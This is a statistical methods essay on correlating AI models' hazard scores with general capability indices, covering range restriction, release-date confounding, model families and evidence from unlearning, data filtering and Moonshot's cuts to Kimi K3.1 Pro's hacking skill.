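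A more recent table from Epoch AI also lacks compute figures for newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and even some open-weight models, such as Kimi K2.6.

The ECI covers more of the list, but it is missing models at both ends. It normally excludes models from before 2023 and those with fewer than four informative scores. Epoch AI relaxed these rules for its analysis of progress, but only went back to December 2021, so GPT-2 XL and davinci-002 (a version of GPT-3) are still missing. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has the second-longest time horizon on the list, is missing too. The December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3 also had no ECI at the time, but has one now.

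Adding the older models hardly changed the index. Claude 3 Haiku moved the most, from 97th to 102nd place. The choice of models can affect a hazard correlation much more, as the next examples show.

Principal-component scores exclude the most models because they need a nearly full table of results. If each score has a 10% chance of being missing, independently of the others, a model has only a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of having all 12. Anyone can run missing tests on a model they can download, which is one reason these studies also tend to use open models. Ren and colleagues' chat models are all open-weight, and none is on METR's list. Ruan and colleagues also used only open models in their main analysis.

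Filling in missing scores keeps more models in an index, but each model still needs a minimum number of actual scores. Epoch AI required at least eight for its principal-component analysis, twice the ECI's minimum of four. New and rarely tested models are the most likely to be excluded.

### Range restriction

Among the 15 models with compute figures, compute and time horizon correlate at 0.84 on logarithmic scales. The correlation falls to 0.50 without GPT-2 XL and davinci-002, because these two models used far less compute than the others and can complete only tasks that take a person a few seconds.

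*Range restriction* is the opposite effect, in which a narrower range of ability weakens the correlation. To calculate its size, rescale the index and the hazard score so that each has a standard deviation of 1 in the full sample. If their correlation is r, then

hazard score = r × index + remainder

and the remainder has a variance of 1 − r². Now keep only models within a narrower band of ability, so that the standard deviation of the index falls to u. If the line and the scatter around it stay the same, the index contributes a variance of r²u² to the hazard score and the remainder still contributes 1 − r². The new correlation is the standard deviation that comes from the index divided by the total standard deviation:

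r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.27/√(0.19 + 0.073), or about 0.53. R-squared falls from 0.81 to 0.28, although general ability still affects the hazard score in the same way.

The formula works well on METR's list. Across the 26 models with an ECI, the correlation between the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon is 0.945. The ECI scores of the 13 models released from April 2025 onwards have a standard deviation of 3.0 points, compared with 7.8 for all 26, so u, the ratio of the two, is 0.38. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.74 among these newer models, and the actual correlation is 0.72.

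The slope is nearly the same in both samples, with the time horizon doubling every 4.8 ECI points in the full sample and every 4.9 among the newer models. Comparisons between wide and narrow samples should therefore include slopes as well as correlations. If the slopes match and only the correlations differ, the link between hazard and capability has probably not weakened.

The formula applies only if the researcher chose the models by their index scores. Selection can instead depend on hazard scores, for instance when developers publish results only for models that did well on a hacking test. That kind of selection can also flatten the slope.

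### Release date as a common cause

A wide range of release dates also strengthens a correlation, because capability and hazard scores both rise over time.

Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL to Claude Opus 4.5, which were released six years apart and would rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, which tests how well models understand long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, and models that close in age can easily rank differently on different tests. Epoch AI thinks wide date ranges help explain why time horizons and FrontierMath correlate highly with other benchmarks, even though current models differ on them.

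Hazard scores show the same pattern. *FUSE* tested twelve commercial models on 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. The models rank in nearly the same order on the 304 hazard-specific questions as on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The rank correlation between release date and the share of all questions answered correctly is 0.85, so release date predicts these scores about as well as many capability indices would. The first six models, released between March 2023 and November 2025, are in the same order by date and by score. Among the six from 2026, the correlation is −0.26, but six models are too few to rule out a moderate positive correlation.

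A *partial correlation* adjusts for date. It is equivalent to fitting a straight line of each score against release date and then correlating the two sets of residuals. The formula needs only three ordinary correlations, where x is the index, y is the hazard score and t is the release date:

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xt × r_yt) / √((1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²))

If two scores each correlate with date at 0.9 and have no other connection, they correlate with each other at 0.81. The numerator is then 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, so the partial correlation is 0.

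Across the 26 models with both an ECI and a time horizon, release date has a correlation of 0.873 with the ECI and 0.825 with the logarithm of the time horizon. Controlling for release date lowers the correlation between the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon from 0.945 to (0.945 − 0.720)/√(0.238 × 0.319), or about 0.82. Release date therefore explains some of the correlation, but among models of the same age, those with a higher ECI still tend to have much longer time horizons.

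The main objection to this adjustment is that it also removes real growth in capability. Models from 2025 have longer time horizons than models from 2023 largely because they are more capable. If developers' methods improve every year and raise general ability and hacking skill together, then the shared rise over time is part of the relationship the researcher wants to measure. The raw correlation is better for judging whether future, more capable models are likely to be more hazardous, while the partial correlation is better for judging whether the more capable of two models from the same month is likely to be more hazardous.

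Adjusting for release date also makes measurement error a larger share of the variation in scores. Release date accounts for 76% of the variation in the ECI scores of these 26 models. If random error made up 4% of the variation before the adjustment, it would make up about 17% of what remains. Measurement error may therefore explain some of the fall in the correlation.

Release dates can be uncertain too. *FUSE* gives August 13, 2026 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while Epoch AI gives April 24. The two dates may refer to different versions of the model, but in a sample from a single year, a gap of almost four months could noticeably change the adjustment.

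### Small samples and related models

With n independent models, a correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is further from zero than roughly

t / √(n − 2 + t²)

where t is the cutoff from the t-distribution, which is 2.23 for 12 models and 2.78 for six. The threshold is about 0.58 for 12 models, close to the 0.57 that *FUSE* uses, and 0.81 for six. For 26 models it is 0.39.

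*FUSE* reports a correlation of 0.557 between knowledge and defence (how well a model resists attempts to extract dangerous help), just below this threshold. The 95% interval narrowly excluded zero, but a test that randomly shuffles the scores gave a p-value of 0.062, and *FUSE* treats neither result as confirmation.

Even this threshold assumes that the 12 models are independent. Four are Claude models, four are GPT models, three are DeepSeek models and one is a Kimi model. Models from one developer often share training data, methods and safety filters, so a second model from the same developer adds less information than an unrelated one would.

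In *FUSE*, the three Claude Opus models returned empty replies in 68% to 79% of turns, probably because a filter outside the model removed the text. *FUSE* counts an empty reply as a successful refusal, so all three got high defence scores. These scores count as three data points in the sample, but they may largely reflect one company's filter.

A rough formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the models come in families of m, and that siblings correlate at a on the index and b on the hazard score. If the index and the hazard score are unrelated, their correlation varies by chance about as much as it would with

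n / (1 + (m − 1)ab)

independent models. Twelve models in four families of three, with a and b both at 0.7, are worth only about six independent ones. The threshold for significance then rises from 0.58 to about 0.81.

Resampling by family takes these connections into account. A researcher with ten families would:

- draw ten families at random, allowing repeats;
- include every model from each family drawn, twice if the family came up twice;
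- calculate the correlation;
- repeat this several thousand times and report the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling individual models instead would treat siblings as independent, and the interval would usually be too narrow.

Family resampling doesn't work well with only four families, because there are just 35 different combinations to draw. A simpler check is to leave out one family at a time. For *FUSE*'s correlation between knowledge and defence, the results are:

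| Family left out | Models left | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0.56 |
| GPT | 8 | 0.18 |
| Kimi | 11 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 0.71 |
| Claude | 8 | 0.90 |

Removing the GPT models leaves almost no relationship, while removing the Claude models leaves a very strong one. The original 0.56 therefore depends mostly on which companies are in the sample.

METR's list has the same problem on a larger scale, since 24 of its 33 models come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its four DeepSeek models appear to build on one pretraining run. Epoch's compute figures for them range only from 3.4 to 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while their time horizons range from 18 to 31 minutes.

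Testing the same models many times does not solve the problem either. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety test covering different languages and countries, evaluated ten models in ten languages, giving 100 pairs of scores. Accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU correlated at −0.47 with the success rate of attacks on the models, so higher accuracy went with greater resistance. With 100 independent observations, that would be highly significant. But after the researchers subtracted each model's and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. The original correlation came from overall differences between the ten models and between the ten languages, so the effective sample was much smaller than 100.

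### Comparing indices on shared models

METR's list also shows how a difference between two indices can be missed when they cover different models. The table gives each index's correlation with the time horizon, again using logarithms of compute and time horizon.

| Index | All available models | The 12 shared models | The 12 shared models, adjusted for date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.84 (15 models) | 0.50 | 0.73 |
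| ECI | 0.94 (26 models) | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Using every available model for each index understates how much the choice of index matters. The correlations are then 0.84 and 0.94, a gap of 0.10, but the gap is 0.46 on the 12 models that have both a compute figure and an ECI. Compute had a higher correlation on its own sample mainly because that sample included GPT-2 XL and davinci-002.

The gap doesn't depend on any one developer. When each of the six developers is left out in turn, the correlation stays between 0.35 and 0.59 for compute and between 0.94 and 0.98 for the ECI. However, some of the compute figures are very rough, particularly those for GPT-5 and Grok 4. The ECI now includes time horizons among its benchmarks, and if the ECI scores used here did too, the overlap would slightly inflate the ECI's correlation.

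Adjusting for release date narrows the gap to 0.16 because it raises the correlation for compute and lowers it for the ECI. Compute and release date are almost unrelated among these 12 models (correlation 0.03), so date adds information that compute lacks. That information is most likely about better training methods, which the ECI already reflects through the models' test scores.

Restricting a comparison to models that both indices cover can leave very few. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* checked its own capability scale against OpenCompass, a public leaderboard, and found only six models on both. Dropping one model that the two scales ranked differently raised the correlation to 0.87, but left only five models. Combining editions of the leaderboard would not have helped, because OpenCompass makes its questions harder each time. Qwen2.5-72B's score fell from 70.3 to 57.3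 and then to 49.9 over three editions, although the model had not changed.

Researchers should compare two indices only on the models both cover. They can also report the correlation for each index's full sample, with the number of models and the range of release dates, but the difference between the two full-sample correlations does not measure the effect of switching indices.

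## Models trained to lack a hazardous skill

The correlations so far come almost entirely from models whose developers, as far as anyone knows, were not trying to separate a hazardous skill from general ability. Such a sample can't show whether they could have done so. Suppose that a model's hazard score follows

hazard score = a + b × ability + c × removal

where removal is 1 if the developer took hazardous material out of the model and 0 if not. If removal is 0 for every model in the sample, the last term disappears, and the data fit c = 0 just as well as c = −40. However strong the correlation, it contains no information about c.

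In real samples, some models may have had material removed from their training data without outsiders knowing. According to *Deep Ignorance*, by August 2025 several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. A researcher therefore can't add removal to the regression as a variable. The best way to estimate c is to compare two models that differ in removal and in little else.

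### Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Li and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 with two chat models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. They used *unlearning*, which removes knowledge from a trained model. Their method compares the model's internal activity when a prompt describes it as a novice in a field, such as penetration testing, and when a prompt describes it as an expert. Further training then pushes the activity in the novice direction when the model processes hazardous text, and keeps it close to the original when the model processes Wikipedia text. The training used no WMDP questions.

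The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. Guessing gives 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 44.2 | 40.5 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
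| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

Both models lost almost 90% of their above-chance score on biosecurity, but only 4% and 8% of their above-chance score on MMLU. Simple classifiers used to find the right answers in the models' internal activity did only slightly better than chance, so the training seems to have done more than suppress the answers in the models' output.

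MMLU's virology questions are introductory, yet both models fell to about chance on them. The size of the general loss therefore depends on how much of the index consists of subjects like virology. The next table shows the percentage-point fall in three possible indices, assuming MMLU's 57 subjects count equally. For comparison, the average of the two targeted hazard scores fell by 27.1 points for Zephyr-7B and 31.0 for Yi-34B.

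| Index | Fall for Zephyr-7B | Fall for Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU without virology and computer security | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| All of MMLU | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Virology and computer security only | 21.3 | 33.5 |

On the narrowest index, Yi-34B's general score falls by more than its hazard score, so the model appears to have become worse overall. On either broad index, the hazard score clearly falls by more than the general score. Leaving out the two related subjects changes the result by only about a point, and by less if every question counts equally, because those subjects have fewer questions than average. An index based on training compute would show almost no change, since the unlearning used at most 1,000 batches of text.

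The study also included GPT-4, which gives three unmodified models in all. Across these, MMLU and WMDP biosecurity scores correlate at 0.99. Three models are far too few to estimate a correlation, but they show how misleading a high one can be. A line fitted to them predicts a biosecurity score of 73% for Yi-34B after unlearning, given its MMLU score of 69%. Its actual score is 31%, a residual of −42 percentage points. Adding the two unlearned models to the sample lowers the correlation to 0.62.

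Other unlearning methods did much worse. One, selective synaptic dampening, weakens the parameters that matter more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. It lowered Zephyr-7B's biosecurity score by 10 points and its MMLU score by 17, which put the model almost exactly on the line through the three unmodified models. If Li and colleagues had tried only that method, they might have concluded that hazardous knowledge was inseparable from general ability, so a failed attempt at removal is weak evidence that removal is impossible.

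The effect on related subjects also depends on which subject is removed. Li and colleagues used their own method to remove ordinary MMLU subjects from Zephyr-7B. Removing physics lowered the physics score from 39% to 22%, about chance, but related maths subjects lost only one point. Removing international and professional law lowered the score on those subjects from 57% to 23%, and the jurisprudence score fell even further, from 71% to 32%.

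### Filtering biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on data filtered to exclude hazardous biology knowledge, whereas unlearning starts with a model that already has such knowledge. Their stricter filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a list of hazardous biology vocabulary. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. A looser version used a classifier to recover some harmless documents in the final phase.

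All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models reached that total by reading some of the remaining text more than once. Training each model took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and filtering added less than 1%. With compute as the index, the filtered and unfiltered models have the same predicted hazard score, so the whole effect of filtering appears in the residual.

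The size of the measured effect depends on the hazard test. The team stopped training the unfiltered model when it reached 50% on WMDP's public biology questions. But always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model could lose nearly all its hazardous knowledge and still score far above the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two stricter versions of the test. One drops the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other hides the options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. The filtered models scored at chance on the version with hidden options. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than models treated with *circuit breaking*, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text.

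For general ability, O'Brien and colleagues used two tests of common sense (PIQA and HellaSwag), a test of predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and MMLU. They split MMLU into parts:

- 53 subjects outside biology, to measure general knowledge;
- high school and college biology, to measure harmless biology that a model should keep.

They found no apparent net loss outside biology. Virology and medical genetics are in neither part, because they overlap too much with WMDP.

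Excluding biology can't have changed the overall score much. Even if filtering had lowered the model's score by 25 points on each of the four biology subjects, the average over all 57 subjects would have fallen by less than 2 points. The exclusion matters more for judging the loss in biology itself. If the same split were applied to Li and colleagues' results for Zephyr-7B, neither part would include the 30-point drop in virology, while college biology would show a loss of less than a point.

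These are small models, and the tests mostly measure factual knowledge. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the science it still knows. The experiment is strong evidence that hazardous facts are separable at this size, but weaker evidence about practical skills in larger models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried to reduce a practical skill, hacking, in a much larger model. The model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is an open-weight model from October 2026 that builds on Kimi K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that its hacking ability rose steadily as Moonshot scaled up its later training. The company traced the rise to security material in the general data for a late training phase and in the tasks the model practised in reinforcement learning. It removed the material from both and kept general coding tasks.

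Moonshot then compared the resulting model with a version trained without the cuts. In its in-house hacking test, a model gets the source code of real software with a recently disclosed flaw and has to exploit it. The hacking scores below are from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The coding scores are from a different in-house test, reported in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

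| Version | Hacking test | Long coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 55.95% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | – |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% | 61.2% |

The cuts lowered the hacking score by 9.5 points, from 90.5% to 81%. This somewhat understates the loss of skill, because the original score was close to the ceiling. The share of tasks the model fails doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. The drop is equivalent to 4 ECI points if the test's S-shaped curve is as steep as ARC-AGI's, and 10 if it is as shallow as WeirdML's. A model's ECI typically has error bars of about 3 points, so an outsider might miss a 4-point gap.

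The released model's general scores are high. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. It also did better than K3 in coding. But neither Constantin nor Maier gives a general score for the version without the cuts, so how much the cuts reduced general capability is unknown. K3.1 Pro had far more reinforcement learning than K3, which could have raised its coding score by more than the cuts lowered it.

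Comparing the released model with K3 would give the wrong sign for the effect of the cuts. The released model scores 48 points higher than K3 on hacking but only 5 points higher on long coding tasks. Using compute as the capability index would give a similar result. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as K3, and the two models share their pretraining. Apart from the extra reinforcement learning, whose size Moonshot hasn't published, all three versions would have about the same compute. The released model would therefore look much more hazardous than its index predicts, even though its developer deliberately reduced its hacking skill.

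*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* ranks Kimi K3 third on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. But in an evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 came before the announced cuts, so a hazard score that is low relative to a model's general ability doesn't prove that anyone deliberately removed the skill.

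An index that includes hacking tests, as the ECI does, would also hide part of the effect of the cuts, so a researcher should remove those tests first. The coding tests should stay in, because Moonshot wanted to preserve ordinary coding skill.

K3.1 Pro kept most of its gain in hacking despite the filtering of its training data. The unfiltered version scored 57 points higher than K3, and the filtered version scored 48 points higher, or about 83% of the gain. On the logit scale, which adjusts for the ceiling on scores, it kept about 73%. Perhaps Moonshot's filter missed a lot of material, or K3's original pretraining had already taught the model most of what it needed. General practice at coding may also improve hacking, which would make this skill harder to separate from general capability than the facts in WMDP.

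### Losses outside the index

Leaving related subjects out of the index can hide a loss of useful ability. Doctors need to know about viruses, and people who defend computer networks need to know how attacks work. Yi-34B's fall from 84% to 46% in computer security would matter to anyone who used the model for that work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes too much, and that most cybersecurity knowledge is useful for both attack and defence. They think biology is easier because some of its knowledge, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, is mainly useful for attack.

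The objection is correct that removal does damage, but putting the subjects back into a broad index barely reveals it. Zephyr-7B's 30-point loss in virology lowers its MMLU average by only half a point, so someone who saw only the average would not know that the model had lost all its measurable knowledge of the subject. A narrow index makes the loss visible, but then the model's hazardous skill no longer looks separate from its general ability.

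It is better to report the related subjects separately, next to a broad index that excludes them. The broad index shows whether removing the skill made the model worse in general, and the separate scores show how much less useful it became to people who work in the field. The separate scores should include the subjects closest to the hazard, since those scores are likely to fall the most. For *Deep Ignorance*, that would mean reporting virology and medical genetics as well as high school and college biology.

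For K3.1 Pro, the most useful addition would be to test the versions with and without the security data cuts on defensive tasks, such as finding and repairing flaws in old code. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open-weight models help organisations inspect and secure their own software. Removing security data could weaken that benefit, and a general coding score might not show the loss.
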